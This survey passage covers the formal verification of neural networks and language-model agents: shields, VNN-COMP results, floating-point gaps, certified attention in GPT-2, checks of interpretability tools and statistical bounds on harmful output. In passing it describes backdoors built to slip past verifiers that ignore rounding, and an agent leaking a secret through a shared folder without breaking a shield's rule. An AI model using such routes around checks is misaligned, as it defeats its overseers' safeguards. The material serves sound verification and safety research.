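A synthesis tool needs a list of state variables, a rule for how they change, and a formula for the unsafe states. For the car, each of these fits on one line.

For an agent that uses a language model to answer email and to write and run programs, the state has to include everything that affects whether the agent will later violate the specification: the text it is working from, the files it can change, the servers it can reach and the people who read its messages. The text alone could be 100,000 tokens long, which makes 100,000 variables, each with tens of thousands of possible values.

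A bigger obstacle than the number of variables is that nobody has an equation for how a person will respond to an email. Linear systems can have thousands of state variables, and model checkers handle circuits with thousands of latches, but in those cases engineers know exactly how the state changes. A tool could soundly allow for every possible response, but then the environment would win most games of practical interest. For example, no controller that sends useful emails can guarantee that no reader will ever misuse one. "Harm" also has no formula comparable to d < 0.

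Synthesis is more promising for a narrow rule at the boundary between the agent and its computer. Suppose the agent must not send anything over the network after it has read a confidential file. The state is then a single bit recording whether the agent has read such a file. A small controller, which researchers call a shield, can track this bit and block forbidden actions. Synthesis treats the language model as part of the environment, so the guarantee holds whatever the model's weights or size. But the guarantee covers only the rule as written. If the agent copies the file into a shared folder and another program uploads it, the secret gets out without the agent breaking the rule.

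## Neural network verifiers, 2017 to 2026

Neural network verifiers are the youngest of the four tool families. In 2017 they handled networks of 300 ReLUs, and by 2022 their annual competition, VNN-COMP, included a network with 138 million parameters. They scale mainly by computing linear bounds on what a network can output and using a search that splits the problem wherever those bounds are too loose.

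### Bounding outputs with straight lines

Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer of a network computes

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

Plain intervals put both y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, so if the next layer adds them, the sum is put between −4 and 4. But y₁ and y₂ can't both be 2, because the first needs x₂ = 1 and the second needs x₂ = −1. A verifier that stores y₁ and y₂ as linear expressions in the inputs finds that y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which gives the exact bounds of −2 and 2.

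A ReLU is harder because max(0, y) is not linear. If y is never negative, the ReLU outputs y, and if y is never positive, it outputs 0. If y can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

a·y ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

This is the linear relaxation of the ReLU. The upper line joins the function's values at l and u, and any slope a from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. For y₁, with l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is y₁/2 + 1. At y₁ = 0 it allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0.

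Let the network's output be f = max(0, y₁) + max(0, y₂), and let the specification be f ≤ 2.5. Intervals give f ≤ 4. The linear relaxation gives

f ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The true maximum is 2, so the specification holds, but neither bound proves it.

### Splitting on ReLUs

Branch and bound closes the gap by considering each side of a ReLU separately:

- If y₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, so f = max(0, y₂) ≤ 2. This side is finished.
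- If y₁ ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs y₁. The bound is then f ≤ y₁ + y₂/2 + 1, which can still reach 3, so the verifier splits on y₂ as well.
  - If y₂ ≤ 0, then f = y₁ ≤ 2.
  - If y₂ ≥ 0, then f = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The three finished cases cover every input, which proves the specification. With n undecided ReLUs there could be up to 2ⁿ cases, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

The strongest verifier in the record, α,β-CROWN, takes its name from two refinements of this scheme. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, to make the final bound as tight as it can. The β stands for multipliers that feed the conditions from each split back into the bounds. For example, if y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, then x₁ = (y₁ + y₂)/2 can't be positive, even though the input range alone would let it reach 1. Both refinements run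 on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. Brix and colleagues report that every team used ordinary processors in 2020, and that by 2022 all of the top three used graphics processors with branch and bound.

A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. With five inputs, halving each range once gives 32 boxes, but with 3,072 inputs it gives more than 10⁹²⁴. This is one reason effective input dimension matters so much. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

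### From ACAS Xu to VGGNet16

Reluplex, the 2017 tool by Katz and colleagues, extended the simplex algorithm from linear constraints to ReLUs. It treated the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, solved the linear part of the problem, and then repaired any pair that didn't match. It split a ReLU into its two linear cases only when repeated repairs failed. Its main test was ACAS Xu, the family of 45 collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each.

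The ACAS Xu networks are still in the competition, so they provide a rare constant benchmark. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2026, each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN often needed only about two seconds.

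Going from two days to 116 seconds is a speed-up of about 1,500 times. Part of it comes from newer hardware, and developers have had nine years to tune their tools to these particular networks. A speed-up of this size would let a full search tree cover only ten or eleven more ReLUs, because log₂(1,500) is about 10.6. Networks in the competition have grown by far more than eleven ReLUs, so the tools must be avoiding splits on most of them.

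The results of SuperSimple, which never splits, support this explanation. On a set of malware classifiers with up to 1.5 million parameters, it proved 120 properties, one fewer than α,β-CROWN. On harder sets, splitting was essential. Across the regular track (the problem sets that at least half of the participants voted to include), SuperSimple completed 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN completed 1,982. Some of that difference is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

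A problem set called ReluSplitter shows the same thing from the other direction. Its proposers take a network and rewrite it so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. If z is always positive, for instance, one can replace it by

c + max(0, z − c) − max(0, c − z)

for some c in the middle of z's range. The result always equals z, but a verifier now faces two ReLUs that can go either way. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems in this set, 96 of them with proofs. SuperSimple proved only 28.

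The largest network in the competition had 855,600 parameters in 2020 and 42 million in 2021, though many of the 42 million were zeros. VGGNet16, with 138 million, was added in 2022 and was still the largest in 2026. These sizes reflect what people chose to propose, and people can propose a large network whether or not any tool can verify much about it. The figures therefore shouldn't be used to fit a growth curve, and four years without a larger network don't show that the tools have reached a limit. Storing the weights is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 138 million parameters take about 550 MB and the competition's graphics processors have up to 24 GB. Brix and colleagues instead pointed to the number of neurons whose bounds a tool must store when every pixel can change.

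The organisers have no measure of progress from year to year. One set of problems from 2020 stayed in the next two competitions as an unscored extra, but by then the tools had solved nearly all of it. Brix and colleagues proposed permanently scoring one difficult set from each year. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still listed sets for tracking progress as an idea for the future. Some of the material for a controlled comparison exists, because 15 of the 24 sets in the 2026 regular track have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names. Someone would need to run the older tools on the same problems and hardware as the newer ones, and allow for how closely each tool had been tuned to its own year's sets.

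### Parameters and inputs in 2026

The following table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, on nine of the sets.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
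| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

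The contrast is sharpest between the image generators and the vision transformers. One generator has 68 million parameters, but only five of its inputs vary. One sets the distance at which it should draw a car, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the generated image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems in this set. The vision transformers are about 900 times smaller than that generator, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 problems open. However, it had about ten times as long for each generator problem, and many of the generator problems ended with a counterexample, which can be easier to find than a proof.

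Parameter counts can also mislead for the lattice networks. To convert these networks into a form most tools accept, their proposer stacked separate computations into single large layers, which filled the weight matrices with zeros. The weights are also randomly generated rather than trained.

No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers. Many values in these networks can only be +1 or −1, and the operation that produces them jumps between the two, so straight-line bounds fit it poorly. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that some networks of this type translate directly into SAT problems, so a SAT solver may suit them better.

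The results also depend on how proposers chose the problems. The CIFAR-100 set, like the transformer set, leaves out images that simple bound propagation could verify, but it keeps some with known counterexamples.

Ladner and colleagues' overview of the sets needs to be read with some care. It still labels seven of them "extended", including VGGNet16 and the vision transformers, although all seven counted towards the regular track in 2026. The labels appear to be left over from 2025. For Yolo, an object detector, the overview lists between 1 and 308 varying inputs, but the network takes a colour image with 8,112 values.

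α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%. Nearly a third of the track's problems come from the small sentence classifiers of safeNLP, so the failures are more informative than the total. Of the 209 problems it left unsettled or got wrong, 77 concern the vision transformers and 113 come from four sets of image classifiers with hundreds or thousands of varying inputs.

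### A verifier that Claude wrote

The runner-up, vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, whose developers have worked on it since before the 2021 competition. Bak also helps organise the competition, but all tools go through the same automated evaluation.

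The same research group maintains an older, human-written verifier, nnenum. In 2026 it settled 1,378 problems and gave 58 answers that the organisers marked as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, while Vibecheck gave no such answers. nnenum solved fewer problems than Vibecheck partly because it ran without a graphics processor and on only half of the sets.

Vibecheck mostly combines published techniques, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, integer programming and branch and bound. Its developers describe their branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". On most sets it matched α,β-CROWN or came slightly behind, and it settled one more TinyImageNet problem. So AI made it much easier to build a verifier close to the best available, but this result doesn't show that AI has extended the range of networks that anyone can verify. Tests on thousands of problems detected no errors,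 which is good evidence for the code, but nobody has proved that vibecheck is sound.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Two networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. The example above computed y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then added them to get 2x₁. Another network could get the same sum from y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₁. Plain intervals give an output range of −4 to 4 for the first network and the exact range, −2 to 2, for the second.

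Certified training pushes a network towards the second form. Besides lowering the error on each example, as ordinary training does, it propagates a box around the example through the network and lowers the error for the worst outputs that the bounds allow. For an image classifier, those outputs combine the lower bound on the correct label's score with the upper bounds on all the others. If the correct label still scores highest, bound propagation has already proved local robustness for that image. Plain interval bounds can overestimate the worst-case error, so newer methods combine it with the error on images that an attack has altered to fool the network.

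Konstantin Kaulen used one such method to train six classifiers for the 2026 competition. Each has seven layers. Four use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These four are a standard and a wide network for each of two sizes of pixel change. The other two, one standard and one wide, use TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

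| Images and largest change per pixel value | Width | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
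| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Training for verification greatly reduces accuracy. Ordinary classifiers have labeled more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly since about 2016. The networks trained to withstand changes of 2/255 get about 84% right, and those trained for 8/255 only about 57%. In 2023, Brix and colleagues called the loss of accuracy severe and said this was why most competition networks came from training that ignored verification.

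Verification also still takes a lot of computing after certified training. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing without producing an answer. These unresolved cases can make it impossible to tell which network is better. For changes of 2/255, the standard network is robust and correct on between 66.0% and 72.6% of the images, depending on how the unresolved cases would turn out. The range for the wide network is 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be more robust even though it has fewer proofs.

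### What the proofs cover

In about two thirds of the problems in the 2026 regular track, the verifier must decide whether a network keeps its answer throughout a small region around one example. The regions are often tiny. In a set about indoor robots, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. For a CIFAR-10 image whose pixel values can each change by 1/255, the region makes up about one part in 10⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible images. Most possible images are meaningless noise that a proof doesn't need to cover, but a photograph of the same object from another angle also lies far outside the region.

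Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification would ideally cover every input the network will meet in use, but that this set usually has no mathematical definition. Researchers therefore approximate it with small regions around known examples.

Some specifications come from the application. Under one ACAS Xu specification, the network must not report "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The system's designers could write this down because each of the network's five inputs has a physical meaning. Proofs about databases, power grids and controllers use similar specifications.

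The 2026 competition also introduced a richer specification language, which can refer to several networks at once or to the same network twice. Users can now specify that two networks must agree, or that raising an input must always raise the output. All 50 properties in a new set about monotonic behaviour in the ACAS Xu networks were false.

### Wrong answers

A competing tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one, so answering raises its expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. Even so, in the 2026 regular track, the organisers marked 955 answers from Agate as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Its developer attributes some of these to a last-minute bug in the code that reports counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers and α,β-CROWN had one.

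These counts probably miss some false proofs. Organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. One benchmark set, SoundnessBench, addresses this with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. The one error counted against α,β-CROWN and eight of those counted against NeuralSAT came from this set.

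An error can also come from software that the verifier relies on. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) describe one such case in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Marabou, which came second that year, passed part of the vision transformer problem to a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been counterexamples. A rival team discovered the fault.

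Proof certificates would help here, and Marabou can produce them for some types of network. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic and that a checker with exact arithmetic is slower.

### Rounding and real code

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but deployed networks round after every operation. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent the next whole number. Consider a network that computes

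(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

for x between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic the output is x, so a verifier can prove that it is at least 0.5. On a computer that adds in this order, the output is 0. If the software subtracts the two large numbers first, the output is x again. The standard file format for networks doesn't fix the order of operations, so a verifier that reads only this file can't know which result the deployed network will give.

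Researchers have exploited this gap. Cordeiro and colleagues describe Jia and Rinard's method for finding inputs on which a rounded network violates a property that a verifier had proved. Zombori and colleagues built networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. Both groups were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often an ordinary network would break a proved property. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding on CPUs, but they use GPUs for larger networks.

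A more direct solution is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* by running eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of C code, from single operations to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the tasks and a wrong one for 3%. They solved 42% of the tasks about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks.

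CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 tasks. In the category of networks that encode Boolean formulas, ESBMC succeeded only on formulas with five or eight variables. In VNN-COMP 2026, four neural network verifiers solved all 100 problems of a very similar kind, with up to 100 variables, because they did not have to model the computer's rounding.

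The experiment is also a rough measure of how often rounding changes an answer in practice. Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C and re-ran the counterexamples that verifiers had found for 208 false properties. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples still worked.

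## Attempts to verify transformers and language models

Most attempts to verify language models use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its 124 million parameters make it tiny by current standards, but that is still roughly 1,600 times as many as in the vision transformers that the best verifier of 2026 could only partly handle. Researchers have proved properties of individual parts of GPT-2 small, mostly in the first layers.

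### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents each token as a vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. Each layer uses attention to move information between tokens, then applies a small conventional network to each token separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a given token, a head works as follows:

1. It computes a query q from that token, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from every token j up to that point. These are vectors of length 64.
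2. It gives each token a score, sⱼ = q · kⱼ / 8.
3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. It outputs a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ.

Steps 2 and 4 multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas a ReLU network only multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights. Suppose q = 1 + u and k = 1 − u, for some number u between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − u², which is never more than 1. Plain interval bounds put both numbers between 0 and 2, and so their product between 0 and 4. Linear bounds are tighter. Since both numbers are between 0 and 2, the product is at most 2q and at most 2k, so it is also at most the average of these, q + k, which equals 2. This is still twice the true maximum, and each score in GPT-2 small adds up 64 such products. Splitting also helps less than it does for a ReLU,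 because a product stays curved however finely the verifier splits it, while a ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proved that the product of query and key, not the softmax, makes it hard to find an attention head's worst-case output. If the query and the other tokens can all vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens. If the query is fixed, or if each token can only be replaced by tokens from a given list, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time.

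The softmax can still make a verifier's bounds too loose if the verifier doesn't enforce that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose it has bounded the first token's weight between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.2 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.1 and 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 for the second, so the first token always receives the most attention.

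Text causes a further problem because words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts. Verifiers usually draw a small box around each token's vector and check every point in it, including points that don't correspond to any token. A large enough box covers some substitutions, but *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) points out that it doesn't cover insertions, deletions or swaps. The only earlier verifier for such changes works on recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. The equivalence in the paper's title offers a way to apply similar methods to transformers, but only those with one layer.

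Agarwal and colleagues try to convert a one-layer transformer into a recurrent network and then into a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that older verification algorithms can analyse. Their procedure needs a table of the model's output on every text formed by joining two shorter texts, each up to some maximum length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of two tokens, the table would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

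### How errors grow with depth

A verifier usually passes the bounds from one layer to the next, so the errors compound. If every layer doubled the unnecessary width of the bounds, 12 layers would multiply it by 4,096 and 100 layers by about 10³⁰. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw similar growth in conventional ReLU networks when they used plain intervals for some of the inner layers. Their results differed from those of the usual linear bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and 792 in a six-layer one.

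Normalisation can make this worse. GPT-2 normalises a token's vector before each attention step by subtracting the mean of its numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. If a verifier can only establish that the standard deviation is between 0.1 and 1, it must allow for the division making a value ten times larger. But normalisation also limits how large the values can get. The squares of the 768 resulting numbers, before the model rescales them by fixed amounts, add up to about 768, so none can exceed 27.7, however loose the earlier bounds were. This stops the bounds from growing indefinitely, but the numbers are typically about 1 in size, so the limit is rarely tight enough to prove anything.

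### Certified attention in GPT-2

Ataei's method reduces the error within a single head. It treats products of unknowns as new unknowns and requires them to be consistent with one another. In the example above, it would introduce w for u² and use the fact that a square is never negative, which gives the exact bound, 1 − w ≤ 1.

Bounding each operation separately also adds up worst cases that can't occur together. One operation may have its largest error at u = 1 and the next at u = −1, but a verifier that bounds them separately has to add both errors. Ataei bounds them jointly, and the remaining error shrinks with the square of the input change, so making the box ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller.

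On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the new bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, the linear methods behind the winning competition tool, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The experiments tested each head separately by varying its normalised input vectors, so they don't show how much of this gain would remain across several layers in sequence.

Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, also target the products in attention, using linear bounds with adjustable parameters.

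Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) went beyond the first layer in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tried to prove that the token a head attends to most stays the same when every number in the input vectors changes by at most ε. The table compares their method with CROWN. "No failure found" is the share of cases in which random sampling and targeted attacks found no change in that token, so no sound method should exceed it by much.

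| Model and layer | ε | Certified | CROWN | No failure found | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 51.2% | 95.0% | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 43.5% | 72.7% | about 5 |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 78.1% | about 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | about 2,700 |

In the first layer, the method is nearly as good as it could be. In the second, it falls short of the best possible result by about 30 percentage points in GPT-2 small and 50 in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The method also took over a hundred times as long per input on the larger model, even though ε was half as large. The second-layer inputs were only eight tokens long.

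Only the first-layer result is a strict proof. For later layers, the method replaces everything before them with a linear approximation and adds a term for the error this causes. Zhang and colleagues derived a provable limit on that error, but instead used an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. On a small synthetic transformer, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the provable limit, so a strict proof would need an error term at least 75 times larger. Attacks produced no counterexample in 450 tests.

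They also tested whether GPT-2 small would still predict the same next token. They certified this for 45 of 50 inputs when considering only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when considering the whole vocabulary. These results also rely on the estimated error. By the researchers' calibration, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region covered contains no text other than the original.

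A test on BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence in a single set up to 3,500 times wider than the usual box. For one of the two heads in the first layer, the token receiving the most attention stayed the same in 43 to 57% of cases. This is closer to a useful specification, but it covers only one head's attention pattern.

### Verifying interpretability tools

Researchers usually base conclusions about a language model's internals on particular inputs, and verification can test whether those conclusions also hold for nearby inputs. Earlier work identified two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word. Zhang and colleagues checked both heads on 60 prompts with a repeated name. For perturbations of size ε = 0.0005, they certified that the first head's most-attended token stayed the same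 on all 60 prompts, but they could certify this for the second head on only one. The bounds in this layer are nearly tight, so most of the failures to certify the second head probably reflect real changes in attention. At ε = 0.002, they could not certify either head on any prompt.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined two of the field's main tools. A sparse autoencoder takes the vector at some layer, describes it with a few active "features" out of many thousands, and reconstructs the vector from them. Each feature has a label such as "mold growth". A transcoder uses similar features to imitate the conventional network inside a layer. An auditor can learn about the model from these features only if the reconstructions and imitations are close to the originals.

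The specification is that the stand-in's output differs from the model's by at most δ in every coordinate, for every vector h in a box H:

|h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ for an autoencoder, and |MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ for a transcoder

Here MLP is the layer's conventional network. To build H, Ladner and Althoff ran the model on paraphrases of a sentence, recorded the vectors at one token, and took the smallest box containing them. They then used the verifier CORA to prove an upper bound δ, and used attacks to find the largest difference they could produce. The true maximum lies between these two values.

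The autoencoders have far more features than the model has dimensions, 131,072 against 2,048 for Llama 3.2 1B. A simple implementation would track how every input and every feature's approximation error affects the others. Ladner and Althoff instead multiply out the matrices on both sides of the feature layer, which divides the time and memory by the ratio of features to dimensions, 64 for Llama. Checking one layer for one sentence took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

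They obtained bounds for autoencoders from five models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and for transcoders from GPT-2. In an early layer of Llama, the median worst-case difference was between 0.055 and 0.225 when one word was replaced by a synonym, and between 0.19 and 1.9 when a language model had rephrased the whole sentence. The bounds were much larger in later layers of every model. In GPT-2 the attacks also found larger differences in later layers, so the trend isn't just a result of loose bounds.

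Retraining the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 with verification in mind lowered the certified difference by about 90%, but the median was still about 50, even though the values in a typical box varied by less than 1 in either direction. For a very small fixed box (ε = 0.01), retraining raised the median from 11 to 30. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the top 20. Part of the cause is the language model itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases.

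In one example, a request about growing a laboratory sample contained the word "culture". Four of the eight strongest features that Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder assigned to the word related to biology, and an attack within the box removed all four from the top eight. Ladner and Althoff present this as the effect of a synonym, but the attack searched for a vector in the box, and possibly no real sentence produces that vector.

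The proofs also start in the middle of the model. Ladner and Althoff note that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", because bounds carried through the earlier layers become too loose, and the model may also be too large for a single query. They propose covering the whole model with a chain of proofs. Each layer would have its own input box, and each proof would show that the outputs from one layer's box stay inside the next layer's box.

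The boxes are currently too small for this, by a factor of five at GPT-2's layer 6. The paper's other results suggest that this gap will be hard to close. In experiments with fixed boxes, widening the box fivefold, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.5, raised the retrained autoencoder's median certified difference from 95 to about 18,000. The paper suggests retraining the language model, as well as the autoencoder, to be more robust, which could tighten the bounds at every step. Even a complete chain would only show that the autoencoders match the model, and someone would still have to show that the labels are accurate and that no dangerous feature is missing.

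### Memory and multiple processors

Bound propagation normally runs on one graphics processor, which has to hold the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for splitting this data from the training of large models. In their cost model, a network has d layers of width h, and the processor holds C coefficient matrices at a time. The peak memory on one processor is about

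(d + C) · h²

The first technique splits both the weights and the coefficients across P processors, which divides the whole expression by P. On two processors, it reduced peak memory for one very wide layer from 26.8 to 13.5 GB. But for deeper networks it had to use plain intervals in some places, which caused the errors of up to 792 described above.

The second technique splits only the weights and reassembles one layer's matrix at a time. Each processor then needs about

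(d/P + 1 + C) · h²

This does not change the bounds. With four layers and C = 2, two processors reduce the requirement from 6h² to 5h², and no number of processors can bring it below 3h². The measured savings were 34 to 39%, more than the formula predicts, partly because the formula omits overheads that a single processor also carries. Deep networks would benefit more, with the formula falling from 102h² to 4h² for 100 layers and 100 processors, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested only two processors.

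With branch and bound, slopes fill most of the memory instead of weights, because the verifier has to store a separate slope for each undecided ReLU in each of thousands of subproblems. For one image classifier, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Splitting the weights saved no memory and added about 4 MB of overhead. A vision transformer with only 0.3 MB of weights needed about 1 GB of memory.

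A processor that runs out of memory can handle fewer subproblems at a time. With batches of 512 instead of 4,096, the image classifier needed about a seventh of the memory, but the tool processed only an eighth as many subproblems in ten rounds. So the limit during branch and bound is partly one of speed. Splitting the slopes across processors, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin recommend as the next step, would help with speed but wouldn't tighten the bounds.

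### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues used an explanation of how a model works to shorten a proof about its performance. Their models were small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers.

One could prove the accuracy of a model that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 by running it on all 16.8 million inputs. With ten numbers, there would be more than 10¹⁸ inputs. An explanation of how the model works makes a shorter proof possible. Suppose the attention head gives larger numbers higher scores, and the rest of the model copies whichever number gets the most attention. One can then check the scores for the 4,096 pairs of numbers and the copying for each of the 64 numbers, and use the results to find inputs for which the model is certain to pick the largest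 number. The share of such inputs is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs tended to need a better understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the parts of the weights that the explanation didn't account for. They look like noise and may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst case for each one, so the errors add up, much as they do when verifiers are applied to deeper networks.

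Wilson Wu, Gross and colleagues later studied networks trained to combine two reorderings of five objects. Their proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. Running all 14,400 inputs is easy, so the result matters as a test of whether an explanation is good enough to support a proof.

People have to work out the explanation before they can write such a proof. Zhang and colleagues describe the 2024 method as relying on hand-crafted invariants, facts about the model that its designers supplied. Ladner and Althoff cite 2026 work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan that automates the search for circuits and provides guarantees, but for vision models. Gross and colleagues' guarantees also cover only average accuracy on a task with a known right answer.

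### Bounds on the chance of harmful output

Statistical methods avoid reasoning about the weights, so they work on models of any size. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) considers the probability p that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Language models choose each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many answers. A classifier or a person decides which answers are harmful.

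The simplest method is to sample n answers. If none is harmful, the standard Clopper-Pearson formula gives, at 99% confidence,

p ≤ 1 − 0.005^(1/n)

For a thousand harmless answers, this limit is about 0.5%. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about 5.3 million answers, all of them harmless. The confidence level means that the procedure can be wrong in up to 1% of cases, so even this is weaker than a proof. The result also depends on the model's settings. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. (A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common.)

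Their main contribution is a lower bound on p that holds with certainty. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a search finds two harmful answers with probabilities of 2 and 3 in a billion, p is at least 5 in a billion. Random sampling would need about 200 million answers to expect one of them. To find harmful answers faster, the researchers compare the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless answers and steer the search in the direction of the difference. The bound holds even if the steering works badly, because the probabilities still come from the original model.

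A lower bound can prove that a model is at least somewhat unsafe, but it can't prove that the model is safe. A developer could use it to reject a model or to find examples for further training. Upper bounds could support a safety claim, but they are still statistical. Both kinds of bound are affected by the classifier's mistakes and apply only to the prompts tested and to answers up to a chosen length.

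Sampling the prompts as well would give a bound on the average over some distribution of prompts, but attackers don't choose their prompts from that distribution.

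## The human effort behind software proofs, before and after AI

Automatic tools fail when a problem takes too long to compute. Proofs about whole operating systems and compilers were limited instead by how many years experts could spend writing them. Language models have removed much of that limit since late 2025.

### One loop and its invariant

This loop adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1:

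```
sum = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    sum = sum + i
    i = i + 1
```

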